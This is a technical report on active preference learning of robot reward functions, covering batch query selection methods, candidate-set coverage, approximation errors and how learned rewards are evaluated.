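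The run illustrates how the library works but is not a controlled test of the method. It involved one person and one set of trajectories, and the developers did not compare the chosen questions with random ones. Random questions might have worked just as well, since rewarding the highest position alone already favors moving towards the flag.

The example does show that a candidate set can be good enough for estimating weights but not for planning. The program could estimate the weights from clips of a car falling short of the flag, because it needed only trajectories that differed in useful ways. The linear reward then extended the preference for getting further to positions those cars had not reached, and reinforcement learning found a way to get there. If the developers had instead planned by picking the trajectory in the set with the highest reward under the same weights, they would have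 got one of the ten random drives.

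## Drawing several queries at once from the set

In the search described so far, the program chooses one question, waits for the answer and starts again. In batch active learning, the program chooses b questions together, the person answers all of them, and the program updates its belief once, so it draws posterior samples and scores the pool only once every b questions. Several people who share the same preferences can also answer different parts of a batch at the same time. However, the program usually needs more questions overall, because it can't use the answers to some questions in a batch to choose the others.

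Bıyık and Sadigh turned to a finite set mainly because a continuous solver can fill a batch with near copies of one query. A designer could penalise similarity, but the solver would have to adjust all ten queries together, which in the driving simulator means 200 control values instead of 20. With a finite pool, the program already has the feature difference ψ of every query, so it can measure how similar two queries are and drop one if they are too similar.

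### The value of a batch

A batch is worth the information that its b answers provide together:

joint information = H(w) − E[H(w | I₁, …, I_b)]

Here I₁ to I_b are the answers, and E averages over the program's predicted answers. Several queries together can provide much less information than the sum of what each would provide alone. Suppose that the belief is split equally among the weight vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and that the person never makes a mistake. A query with ψ = (2, 0) reveals the sign of the first weight, which is worth one bit. A query with ψ = (2.2, 0.1) reveals the same sign, so the two together are still worth one bit. Pairing (2, 0) with (0, 2) gives two bits, which is enough to identify the person's weight vector.

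Finding the best batch exactly is computationally infeasible. Ten answers have 1,024 possible combinations, and 500,000 queries form about 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ different batches of ten. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, the 2024 journal version of the work, reports that a pool already cut to 200 queries still has 2.25 × 10¹⁶ possible batches. A program that evaluated a million batches per second would need about 700 years to evaluate them all.

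### Choosing ten queries from two hundred

The practical methods choose a batch in two stages. The program first scores every query in the pool individually and keeps the B best, which prevents it from filling the batch with queries that are unusual but uninformative. It then picks b of those B queries. Bıyık and Sadigh used B = 200 and b = 10, and compared four ways of picking the final b.

Greedy selection takes the b highest scores. Similar queries have similar scores, so the batch tends to consist of near copies.

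Medoid selection groups the B feature differences into b clusters and takes the medoid of each, the member with the smallest average distance to the rest of its cluster. K-means would instead return the average of each cluster, which may not be the feature difference of any pair of trajectories.

Boundary medoid selection first discards every point inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all B points. It then clusters the points on the boundary, which tend to be further apart. Bıyık and colleagues note in the APReL paper that a program can't always find this boundary efficiently, and that the method only works if queries can be mapped to points in Euclidean space.

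Successive elimination works by removal:

1. Find the two queries that are closest together.
2. Remove the one with the lower score.
3. Repeat until b queries are left.

Five made-up queries show how the methods differ. The program has to choose two of them.

| Query | ψ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | (2.0, 0.0) | 0.45 |
| Q2 | (2.2, 0.1) | 0.46 |
| Q3 | (1.8, 0.3) | 0.47 |
| Q4 | (0.2, 2.0) | 0.40 |
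| Q5 | (0.5, 2.3) | 0.42 |

Successive elimination starts with the closest pair, Q1 and Q2, which are 0.22 apart, and removes Q1 because its score is lower. Q4 and Q5 are now the closest, at 0.42, and it removes Q4. Q2 and Q3 are next, at 0.45, and it removes Q2. This leaves Q3 and Q5 as the batch.

Greedy selection would take Q3 and Q2, which are almost the same question. Medoid selection would group Q1, Q2 and Q3 together and take Q1, which is the most central of the three but has the lowest score. Boundary medoid selection would first discard Q3, the highest-scoring query, because it lies inside the shape formed by the other four. In practice these losses are limited, since every query in the second stage already has one of the best scores in the pool. Greedy selection and successive elimination always keep the top-scoring query, and Bıyık and Sadigh's convergence guarantee for these two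 methods depends on this.

The published algorithms measure plain Euclidean distance, so they treat a query and its mirror image as different even though both are the same question. The mirror image of Q3, with ψ = (−1.8, −0.3), is 3.65 away from Q3, further than Q5 is. In a pool of randomly drawn pairs, such mirror images are as common as near copies. A designer can catch them by measuring the distance to both ψ and −ψ and using the smaller one.

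### Determinantal point processes

Successive elimination identifies neighbours by distance and uses the scores only to decide which of the two to remove. In *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that weighs distance and scores together. A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a probability distribution over the subsets of a collection that gives low probability to subsets of similar items. For batches, they use a version restricted to subsets of size b.

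The program first computes the similarity of every two queries i and j,

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical feature differences and close to 0 for distant ones. It then combines similarity with the scores q in a matrix with entries L_ij = q_i^γ · S_ij · q_j^γ. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the rows and columns of L that belong to it. For a batch of two, this works out as

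P(i, j) ∝ (q_i q_j)^(2γ) · (1 − S_ij²)

The first factor is large when both scores are high, and the second falls to zero as the two queries become identical. With σ = 1 and γ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.0085 for Q2 and Q3 from the table, and 0.0388 for Q3 and Q5. The more varied pair is about 4.6 times as probable, despite its lower total score.

Higher values of the exponent γ give the scores more weight relative to variety in the second stage, and at γ = 0 the scores have no effect there. In the example, Q2 and Q3 become the more probable pair only when γ exceeds 9. Raising a second exponent, α, gives variety more weight, but only the ratio of γ to α affects which batch is most probable, so a program that searches for that batch can fix α at 1. The researchers also fixed σ rather than tuning it, setting it to the expected distance between the closest two of b random points in a unit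 cube with one dimension per feature.

To tune γ, they simulated 100 random reward functions for each task. They chose 1 for a linear system and for Tosser, 4 for the Fetch arm and 0 for driving. However, they reported that γ had only a slight effect and that the best value was hard to pick. The choice of 0 for driving suggests that differences in score among the 200 best queries, which the program keeps, matter little for that task. The 2024 experiments used γ = 1 throughout.

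The program looks for the most probable batch under this distribution rather than drawing one at random. Finding it exactly is again NP-hard, so the program starts with the highest-scoring query and repeatedly adds the one that makes the determinant largest. The researchers also developed a slower algorithm with a better guarantee. In 100 trials at each batch size, its batch was at least as good as the faster algorithm's 93 per cent of the time when choosing 3 points out of 200, and 97 per cent when choosing 20. The researchers still used the faster algorithm in their learning experiments to save computing time.

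### Learning from batches

The 2018 tests covered a linear system, whose controls served as the features, and five simulated tasks: driving, Lunar Lander, Mountain Car, a swimming robot and Tosser. The program scored the 500,000 pairs by volume removal, using 1,000 posterior samples per batch. The simulated person made errors according to a softmax model in the linear system and no errors in the other tasks.

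In the linear system, all four batch methods brought the estimate closer to the true weights than random questions did. Successive elimination reached the highest alignment, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. The first three, which select for variety, were significantly better than greedy selection, and successive elimination was significantly better than medoids. This evidence is weaker than it seems because Bıyık and Sadigh pooled readings from nine points in each of ten runs, and readings from the same run are not independent. In the other tasks, the batch methods were hard to tell apart, except in Mountain Car and Tosser, where successive elimination did best.

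In larger tests in 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared the DPP with the four older methods on pools of 100,000 queries, using 100 reward functions that had played no part in the tuning. After 30 questions, the DPP had significantly higher alignment than the older methods in all four tasks, except that it was about equal to successive elimination in the linear system.

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* replaced volume removal with mutual information and again used 500,000 pairs and 100 reward functions per task. The simulated people answered 60 questions, or 90 in Lunar Lander, which has more features. This time the researchers measured the area under each learning curve, so each reward function counted only once in the statistical test. The DPP was significantly better than every other method in four of the five tasks, and successive elimination came first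 in the fifth, Lunar Lander. Greedy selection came last overall, although medoids did no better in Lunar Lander.

The 2024 comparison also included simulated annealing, a general-purpose search that tried to maximise the joint information directly. It came third overall, behind the DPP and successive elimination. The researchers gave it only as much time as their slowest batch method needed, and a longer search could have found better batches, so its ranking doesn't show that joint information is the wrong target.

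The simulated people in the 2019 and 2024 tests never made mistakes, which may exaggerate the benefit of variety. A near copy of a query can help correct a wrong answer, but it adds almost nothing if the person never errs. The 2018 test on a noisy linear system is somewhat reassuring, since greedy selection was the worst batch method there too.

Bıyık and Sadigh also had ten people answer 150 questions each in driving and in Tosser, with batches chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, and about 100 for a reasonably settled estimate in Tosser. The learned weights reflected differences between people. Two participants put less weight on avoiding collisions, one because they preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. In Tosser, some people wanted the far basket and three wanted the near one. Others were unsure how to judge throws that landed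 between the two, and the belief about their weights stayed more uncertain. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that people can teach a robot in batches, but not that batches work better than single questions.

### How much time batching saves

A Stanford AI Lab blog post says batching makes query generation 15 to 50 times as fast. That figure comes from a comparison with continuous search, so it also includes the gain from using a finite pool. The 2024 paper makes the same comparison.

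Its timings allow an estimate of the two gains. The researchers timed the generation of a whole batch and divided by ten to get the time per query. Greedy selection only scores the pool and takes the best queries. A one-at-a-time search of the same pool would have to repeat nearly all of that work for every query, so it should take about ten times as long per query.

| Task | Continuous search, one at a time (seconds per query) | Finite pool, one at a time (estimated) | Finite pool, greedy batches of ten |
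|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 36.4 | 28.5 | 2.85 |
| Tosser | 46.2 | 28.8 | 2.88 |
| Lunar Lander | 69.4 | 30.3 | 3.03 |
| Swimming robot | 146.3 | 28.7 | 2.87 |

By this estimate, the finite pool makes the program 1.3 to 5 times as fast, and batching speeds it up by a further factor of ten. Choosing a varied batch adds little time, since the DPP took at most 0.04 seconds more per query than greedy selection. These times are averages, and in practice the person waits about half a minute before each batch and then answers ten questions without interruption.

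The 2024 paper also compares learning over the first four minutes, and the DPP is clearly ahead of continuous search. At the speeds in the table, the batch method can generate about 80 questions in that time, while continuous search can generate only six for driving and one for the swimming robot. The comparison uses simulated people, who need no time to watch the clips. A real person who took 15 seconds per question could answer at most 16, so the advantage would be smaller.

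The researchers expect that a one-at-a-time search of the same pool would learn more from each question than the DPP does, but they did not run one. In the driving task, larger batches took less time per query but taught the program less per answer. Because early answers carry the most information, the researchers suggest starting with small batches and increasing their size as learning proceeds.

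## How much the finite set and the other approximations lose

An ideal program would consider every trajectory the robot can produce, know the belief about w exactly, plan the whole series of questions in advance and model the person's answers accurately. Real programs approximate all four:

| Ideal | What the program uses instead |
|---|---|
| All possible trajectories | A finite candidate set or query pool |
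| The exact belief about w | An average over M posterior samples |
| The best series of questions | The best next question or batch |
| The softmax model of the person's answers | In some programs, a simpler formula that makes sampling faster |

### What the convergence theorem covers

In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh proved a guarantee for two of their batch methods, greedy selection and successive elimination. With batches of b queries, these methods remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if they can ask b ln(1/ε) times as many questions. An adaptive strategy can use each answer to choose the next question. For b = 10 and ε = 0.05, the batch methods need 10 × ln 20, or about 30, times as many questions for the guarantee to hold. If the best adaptive strategy asks 20 questions, they may need about 600 to be sure of removing 95 per cent as much volume.

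The factor b arises because the proof counts only the pool's highest-scoring query, which both methods always keep, and pessimistically treats the other nine as if they removed nothing. The remaining factor, ln(1/ε), comes from Sadigh's guarantee for single questions. The DPP method also starts each batch with the highest-scoring query, so Bıyık and colleagues could extend the theorem to it in 2019.

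The theorem's first assumption is that sampling a finite pool introduces no error, so the proof treats the best of the K sampled queries as the best query over all possible controls. The theorem therefore can't justify using a finite pool. Its other assumptions are that the response model, the posterior samples and the optimisation introduce no errors.

Without the first assumption, the same argument still compares the program with the best strategy restricted to the same pool. It can also allow for a pool whose best query always removes at least a fraction α of the volume that the best query in the full space would. The program then needs 1/α times as many questions, so α = 0.5 would raise the factor from 30 to 60. But a high α doesn't make a pool useful, because a pool of only nearly identical pairs would also have an α close to 1.

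Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, avoid this problem by requiring only that their program predict the preferred option correctly for every pair in the pool, with a chosen probability of success. They work with responses from language models, but their main response model is the same softmax applied to w·ψ.

The number of answers needed depends on the hardest pair to rank, where the uncertainty about w·ψ is largest relative to w·ψ. Doubling that ratio requires roughly four times as many answers. Shrinking ψ reduces both quantities by the same factor, so two trajectories aren't hard to rank just because they are similar. The hard pairs are those in which gains in some features almost exactly offset losses in others. A larger pool is likely to contain more of these pairs, so the guarantee may require more answers. The guarantee also doesn't cover pairs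 outside the pool, and a robot that plans new trajectories will have to rank those too.

### The best of K random queries

This part examines how good the best query in a random pool is. The calculations here and under the next heading are original to this report.

Suppose a program draws K pairs independently, for example by using random controls. Imagine ranking every pair that this process could produce by its score. Each draw has probability ε of landing in the top fraction ε, so the probability that at least one of the K pairs lands there is

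1 − (1 − ε)^K

For K = 500,000 and ε = 0.00001, the probability that the best query in the pool ranks in the top 0.001 per cent is 0.993. With only 45 independent pairs, the chance of reaching the top 5 per cent is 0.90. These figures apply only to the first question. Later beliefs depend on answers to questions from the same pool, so the pairs are no longer independent of the ranking.

Ten trajectories also form 45 pairs, as in the Mountain Car example, but the formula doesn't apply to them because the pairs share trajectories. Suppose the top 5 per cent of pairs are those that contain a trajectory of some rare kind. Forty-five independent pairs give 90 chances to draw one, while ten trajectories give only ten, the same as five independent pairs. The probability that the ten trajectories form a top pair is then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 0.23.

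This is also the worst case, because any ten trajectories can form five pairs that share no trajectory. By the same reasoning, 1,000 random trajectories contain a pair in the top 1 per cent with probability at least 0.993, although they form almost 500,000 pairs.

A high rank doesn't guarantee a high score either, because queries are ranked only against what the random process tends to produce. A query in the driving simulator has 20 control values. Suppose that a highly informative query requires each of them to lie in a particular third of its range. Only about one random query in 3.5 billion would meet that requirement, so a pool of 500,000 would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of containing one. The pool's best query would still almost certainly rank in the top 0.001 per cent of random queries, but nearly all the queries it outranked would be poor.

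### How densely a set must cover the features

A guarantee about the score itself requires the candidates to cover the feature space. Suppose that every possible trajectory has a candidate within a distance r, measured between their feature vectors. The loss in mutual information then has a limit proportional to r:

1. Take the best possible pair and replace each trajectory with its nearest candidate. Each feature vector moves by at most r, so ψ moves by at most 2r.
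2. Because w has length at most 1, w·ψ also changes by at most 2r for every weight vector.
3. Under the softmax model, the entropy of an answer changes by at most 0.323 bits for each unit of change in w·ψ. The average entropy given w therefore changes by at most 0.65r bits.
4. The probability averaged over the belief changes no more than it would for a single person whose w·ψ changed by 2r, which follows from Jensen's inequality. H(answer) therefore also changes by at most 0.65r bits.

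Mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, so the best pair in the set is at most 1.3r bits worse than the best possible pair.

Assume that each of d features is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and that the robot can produce every combination. Dividing each feature into intervals of 0.1 and placing one trajectory in the middle of each cell then takes 10^d trajectories. That is 10,000 for the four driving features, a million for the six in Lunar Lander and ten billion for ten features.

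With four features, every point is within 0.1 of a candidate, so the loss is at most 0.13 bits. In this example, w·ψ can't exceed 2, and the best first question gives only about 0.1 bits when the belief is uniform over weight vectors of length at most 1. The limit therefore doesn't rule out losing all of that information. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.01 bits in this way would take about 280 million trajectories.

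Good coverage is sufficient to keep the loss small, but it isn't necessary. Under the same uniform belief, the most informative first question compares two trajectories at opposite corners of the feature range, so a set containing only those two would lose nothing on that question. Later questions would need other trajectories, but not necessarily one in every cell.

The loss can also shrink faster than the distance. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, approximate the mutual information around the best query, z*, by

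I(z*) − I(z) ≈ ½ (z* − z)ᵀ M (z* − z)

Here z is a nearby query and the matrix M describes how sharply the score curves in each direction. The score is flat at its peak, so the loss has no term proportional to the distance. Halving the distance therefore reduces the loss to about a quarter. Because the curvature can differ by direction, two candidates at the same distance from z* can lose different amounts of information.

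This approximation suits their response model, in which people prefer items close to an ideal point and answer most reliably when the two items are moderately far apart. With a linear reward and the softmax model, however, a larger difference between the items usually gives more information. The best query tends to lie at the edge of what the robot can do, where the score may still be rising, so the loss can be proportional to the distance.

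### Tests with sets of different sizes

Bıyık and Sadigh wrote in 2018 that increasing K makes the optimisation more accurate. The 2024 version, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, says only that it may. Experiments in this line of work have used pools of different sizes, but they differ in too many other ways to show the effect of size alone.

In *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) tested sets of different sizes. The task was to plan a path for a simplified car with a limited turning radius, using four features. Each candidate was the best trajectory for some weight vector. The researchers chose these vectors either uniformly at random or with their own algorithm, which adds the weight vector that the current set serves worst. Simulated people who never made mistakes then answered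 ten questions. Each question compared the trajectory they had just preferred with a new one, which the program chose at random or by maximum regret.

Learning was slightly slower with larger sets, however the program chose the candidates and questions. Botros and colleagues suggest that the additional trajectories hindered learning instead of providing better questions. For random questions, the slowdown can be explained by the lower chance of drawing the best candidate. If one is clearly the best, ten random draws include it about half the time in a set of 20, but only about a tenth of the time in a set of 100. This doesn't explain why learning was also slower when the program chose questions by maximum regret.

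The choice of trajectories mattered more than their number. Sets built from uniform weights, including larger ones, sometimes contained no trajectory close to the person's optimum, so learning stopped making progress. In a separate planning test with three features, adding three trajectories chosen by the researchers' algorithm gave a median cost 8 per cent above the optimum, compared with 16 per cent for ten trajectories from uniform weights.

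The learning test used one goal location and measured the cost of the resulting behaviour, not how accurately the program estimated w. A set could therefore do badly because it contained no good trajectory, even if the estimate of w was accurate. The slowdown with larger sets may not occur with mutual information, which the researchers did not test.

Nadagouda and colleagues tested sets of 500 and 100 points with ten features. They compared exhaustive search by mutual information with a shortcut that computes an ideal query and then scores only pairs of points close to it. The shortcut learned as well as exhaustive search with 500 points, but stopped improving early with 100. Another shortcut, which used the matrix M to decide which pairs were close, learned as well as exhaustive search even with 100 points, so the smaller set still contained useful questions that the first shortcut missed.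 These results again suggest that coverage as dense as a grid with a spacing of 0.1, which would have needed ten billion points, isn't necessary in practice.

### Noise in the scores

The program estimates every score from posterior samples, so the scores contain errors even when the set is good. In the example of the hurried and the cautious person, one answer raised the belief in the hurried person to 0.95. If the program then draws ten samples, there is a 62 per cent chance that all ten are the hurried person. In that case every question scores zero, and a program with a stopping rule would stop asking.

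With 1,000 samples, the question with the large trade-off usually scores between 0.14 and 0.18 bits; its true value is 0.16. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. These figures assume independent samples, but successive samples from a Metropolis algorithm resemble each other, so a thousand of them may contain much less information than a thousand independent ones.

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, even if each score is correct on average, because the top query is likely to be one whose error is positive. Suppose that every query in a pool is worth exactly 0.16 bits and that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits. The top score would average about 0.20 bits in a pool of 45 queries and 0.25 bits in a pool of 500,000, although the larger pool contains no better query.

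Real errors aren't independent, because the program uses the same posterior samples to score every query. If the samples happen to include too many cautious people, the scores of all the questions about speed and clearance rise together, which hardly affects their order. Queries with similar feature differences also have similar errors, so once a pool covers the feature differences densely, adding more queries increases the bias very little.

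The bias matters most when a designer uses the top score for something other than choosing a question. Comparing two sets by their top scores favours the larger one, and a stopping rule that uses the top score may let the program ask too many questions. Rescoring the chosen query with fresh posterior samples removes this bias. The choice itself is less affected, because if no score is wrong by more than 0.02 bits, the chosen query is at most 0.04 bits worse than the best one in the pool.

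### The simplified response formula

To speed up posterior sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the softmax probability of an answer with

min(1, exp(I w·ψ))

where I is +1 if the person picks A and −1 if they pick B. Every weight vector that agrees with the answer gets the value 1, and the value falls exponentially as the disagreement grows. The logarithm of this formula is simply the smaller of 0 and I w·ψ, which is quick to compute.

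The formula preserves the ratio between two people with exactly opposite preferences. However, it ignores the difference between someone who strongly prefers A and someone who is indifferent. Suppose that a third person cares equally about speed and clearance, that all three people are equally likely at first, and that the person picks A when ψ = (3, −3):

| | Hurried | Indifferent | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
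| w·ψ | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Softmax probability of picking A | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Belief after the answer | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Simplified value for picking A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Belief after the answer | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

Under the softmax model, the hurried person becomes almost twice as likely as the indifferent one. The simplified formula leaves them equally likely, so the program learns less from the answer than it should.

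The simplified value equals the softmax probability multiplied by 1 + exp(−|w·ψ|), which is always between 1 and 2. The simplification can therefore distort the relative probability of two weight vectors by a factor of at most 2 per answer. Over ten answers the distortion could in principle reach a factor of 1,024, but only if one vector implied near-indifference in every question and the other implied a clear preference in every question. The 2018 and 2024 experiments used the same simplified belief for all the methods they compared, so they don't show how much accuracy the simplification loses.

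The formula's effect also depends on where a program uses it. In the volume-removal score, it would give two identical trajectories the lowest possible score instead of the highest, because it assigns them the value 1 for both answers.

### Choosing one question at a time

A greedy program scores each question without accounting for how well it will combine with later ones. Suppose there are two features, every direction of w is equally likely, and the person almost never makes a mistake. The pool contains three questions, with ψ = (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Each would provide almost one bit of information, but (2, 2) scores slightly higher because the larger difference makes mistakes even rarer.

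The program therefore selects (2, 2) first. The boundary of either remaining query is at 45 degrees to the boundary of the first, so the four possible pairs of answers have probabilities of 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. The two questions then provide about 1.81 bits. Asking (2, 0) and (0, 2) would divide the possible directions into four equal parts and provide almost two bits.

Planning two questions ahead would find the better pair, but the program would have to score every possible second question after each answer to every first question. For a pool of 500,000 questions, it would have to compute about 500 billion scores instead of 500,000.

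In this example, the greedy choice loses information only because the pool is incomplete. If the pool also contained a query with ψ = (2, −2), the program would ask that query second and get almost the full two bits.

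## What comparisons within a set can reveal about the reward

The approximations described so far mostly make the robot ask more questions. A candidate set can also prevent the robot from learning part of the reward, no matter how many questions a person answers.

### Directions that no answer reaches

Under the softmax model, the probability of an answer depends on w only through w·ψ. Suppose that every feature difference in the set lies in one subspace S, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Every weight vector is the sum of a part w_S inside S and a part w_⊥ perpendicular to it. Since w_⊥·ψ = 0 for every pair in the set,

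w·ψ = w_S·ψ

Two people who share w_S but differ in w_⊥ therefore give every answer with the same probability. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each by the same factor, so the ratio between the two beliefs never changes.

The prior can still connect the two parts. If w has length at most 1 and the answers show that w_S has length 0.9, then w_⊥ can't be longer than 0.44. But this bound gives no information about the direction of w_⊥. Because the usual prior is symmetric, the mean of w_⊥ under the belief is zero.

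In a set of three trajectories with features (speed, clearance) of A = (1, 1), B = (2, 2) and C = (3, 3), the car leaves more room whenever it drives faster. Every ψ is a multiple of (1, 1), so the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights. That sum is 1 for both the hurried person, w = (1, 0), and the cautious person, w = (0, 1), so both prefer C to B and B to A, and both make mistakes equally often. If the two weight vectors are equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely after a thousand answers. With the uniform prior, the mean of the belief ends up along (1, 1), and its alignment with either person's weights is 0.71.

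Adding one trajectory off the line would help, even though adding thousands on it would not. For example, comparing C with (3, 1) gives ψ = (0, 2). The hurried person is indifferent between the two, while the cautious person picks C 88 per cent of the time.

The feature differences among N trajectories span at most N − 1 dimensions, so learning ten weights takes at least 11 trajectories. If the program only pairs trajectories from the same scenario, each additional scenario raises that minimum by one.

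Features rarely correlate perfectly, but a near-perfect correlation can be almost as bad. The information in an answer about a given direction grows roughly with the square of ψ's component in that direction. If ψ's components along (1, −1) are a tenth as large as those along (1, 1), the program needs about 100 times as many answers to measure the difference between the two weights as accurately as their sum. A designer can check for this before anyone answers a question by computing the principal components of the stored features. A component with little variance marks a combination of weights that the program can learn little about from the set. Rescaling each feature separately doesn't remove the correlation, as the Mountain Car run showed.

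Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested what neural networks do when two features fit the answers equally well. A simulated robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was red in every training comparison. The trained network correctly predicted 98 per cent of new comparisons with the same colours, but only 54 per cent after the researchers swapped the colours. In a two-task version of the experiment, increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the standard methods. But when the task was to push the larger cube, accuracy after the swap was still 99 per cent. If size and colour explain the answers equally well, the result depends on which of them the network happens to learn.

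The researchers then attached a reason to each answer, such as "because the cube is larger", and trained the network to explain the preference through that reason. Accuracy after the swap rose to 82 per cent with 1,000 comparisons per task and 91 per cent with 2,000. Reasons can provide information that is missing from the choices alone, though the reasons here came from a program and were always correct.

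A person's attention can limit what the answers reveal, just as a poor set can. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying a cup or a utensil past obstacles, with a program that tells the person which poorly taught features to focus on. The simulated person then ignores all the other features, so the answers contain no information about how to trade them off against the ones in focus. With one poorly taught feature, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues attribute the decline to the bound on the length of w, which forced the other weights to shrink as that feature's weight grew, although no answer had given any reason to shrink them.

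### How finely error-free answers can locate the weights

A finite set of trajectories limits how precisely a person's answers can reveal w, even if the person never errs and the feature differences span every direction. Ten trajectories form 45 pairs, and with two features each pair has a boundary line w·ψ = 0 through the origin. The 45 lines divide the directions of w into at most 90 sectors, which are at least 4 degrees wide on average. All weight vectors in a sector give the same ranking of the ten trajectories, so no question from the set can distinguish between those vectors.

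A program can find the right sector with seven well-chosen questions. The first answer leaves 45 adjacent sectors, and the next six can reduce these to 23, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1. The program can then predict every remaining answer. An estimate in the middle of a 4-degree sector is at most 2 degrees off, so its alignment is above 0.999.

Individual sectors can be much larger or smaller than the average. Suppose that faster trajectories always have less clearance, and that all 45 feature differences point within 10 degrees of (1, −1) or its opposite. The boundary lines then fall within a band 20 degrees wide, leaving two sectors of at least 160 degrees each. The hurried person's weights lie in one of these sectors, 45 degrees from its middle.

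More features allow more regions, but the regions also have more space to fill. Ten trajectories with four features can divide the weight directions into at most 18,990 regions, and a roughly round region of average size would still be about 7 degrees across.

The width of a sector matters when the robot uses the learned weights to judge trajectories outside the set, but not when it only ever picks from the same ten, because every weight vector in a sector leads to the same choice among them. A robot that only picks from the ten doesn't need the full ranking, just the best trajectory. With a linear reward, only trajectories on the outer edge of the set in feature space can be the best. If six of the ten lie there, the weight directions fall into six wide arcs, and three questions may be enough instead of seven.

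### Why mistakes can remove the limit

The sectors come from assuming that the person never errs. If the person's answers instead follow a known softmax, the limit disappears, because how often they make mistakes shows how strongly they prefer one option.

Consider a set with only three trajectories, with features (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a person with w = (0.8, 0.3). Error-free answers could only place the direction of w in one of six sectors, 60 degrees wide on average. Under the softmax model, this person prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0) in 69 per cent of repeated comparisons. Inverting the formula gives

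w·ψ = ln(0.69 / 0.31) = 0.80

which is the first weight. The person prefers (0, 1) to (0, 0) in 57.4 per cent of comparisons, which gives the second weight, 0.30. With enough repetitions, the program can determine w exactly from three trajectories. If it doesn't know how reliable the person is overall, it learns both weights multiplied by the same unknown constant, and the direction is still correct.

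Estimating the direction with a standard error of 2 degrees would take about 4,700 answers to each of the two questions. Researchers have run sessions of 10 to 150 questions with people, and in sessions of that length a set with varied feature differences is far more useful than repeating the same two questions.

It also requires people's mistakes to follow the curve closely. Suppose a person answers according to the softmax but presses the wrong button one time in ten. A reward difference of 3 then looks like 1.83, and a difference of 1 looks like 0.78. A weight three times as large as another appears only 2.4 times as large, and collecting more answers won't correct the ratio.

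Uneven attention also distorts the direction of the estimated weights. If someone with w = (0.6, 0.6) gives clearance only half the attention they think it deserves, their choice frequencies lead to an estimate of (0.6, 0.3), which is 18 degrees off. As answers accumulate, the program assigns more and more probability to the wrong weights.

Some evidence suggests that attention varies in this way. Merker and colleagues gave 12 people a set of objectives for a robot carrying coffee and had them answer questions with and without a sentence naming the feature to focus on. The learned reward was significantly better with the sentence. This suggests that a feature's influence on a person's answers depends on what someone has just told them as well as on w. The study doesn't isolate that effect, because the method also changes its response model when it gives an explanation. The study also doesn't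 test the shape of the softmax curve. Still, a designer has little reason to rely on repeated answers for precision that the set doesn't provide.

### Three measures of success

Researchers measure what a program has learned in three main ways:

| Measure | What it compares | Requires the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The directions of the true and estimated weights | Yes |
| Agreement on unseen comparisons | The predicted and actual answers | No |
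| Regret | The true reward of the best trajectory and of the one the robot picks | Yes |

The measures can disagree completely. Suppose that the cautious person, w = (0, 1), has answered many questions about A, B and C from the earlier example, and the program has arrived at the estimate ŵ = (0.5, 0.5). The robot can also produce two trajectories, D and E, that were not in the set:

| Trajectory | Features (speed, clearance) | In the set? | Learned reward | True reward |
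|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| B | (2, 2) | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| C | (3, 3) | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| D | (10, 0) | No | 5 | 0 |
| E | (4, 5) | No | 4.5 | 5 |

Within the set, the learned reward matches the true reward, so it predicts every comparison, including how often the person will err. A robot choosing among A, B and C would have no regret. If the robot can choose from all five trajectories, however, it picks D, which leaves no clearance and is worse than C, and its regret is 5.

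For real people, agreement is often the only one of the three measures available. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 analysis of reward functions for self-driving cars, says there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and calls blind trust in the result unacceptable where safety is at stake. Testing on held-out comparisons helps somewhat, but if they come from the same candidate set as the questions, they miss the same errors. In the example, no test made from A, B and C could have exposed the error.

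Alignment would have shown that something was wrong, since it is only 0.71. But a high alignment isn't always reassuring either, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show with a simplified car whose path has two features, length and jerkiness. The true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and two estimates miss them by the same angle:

| Estimate | Alignment | Regret, first goal location | Regret, second goal location |
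|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

The two estimates have equal alignment, but one causes more than six times as much regret as the other at the first goal. Choosing the estimate with less regret at the first goal means choosing the one that does worse at the second.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora also prove that no alignment short of 1 puts a limit on regret. The proof covers all possible planning problems, whose features can be arbitrarily large. In a given problem there is a limit. If the true weights have length 1, the alignment is positive, and no two available trajectories have features more than a distance L apart, then

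regret ≤ L · √(1 − alignment²)

At an alignment of 0.98, regret is at most 0.2L. This bound is useful if L is small compared with the rewards at stake, but it can exceed the difference in reward between a good trajectory and a bad one.

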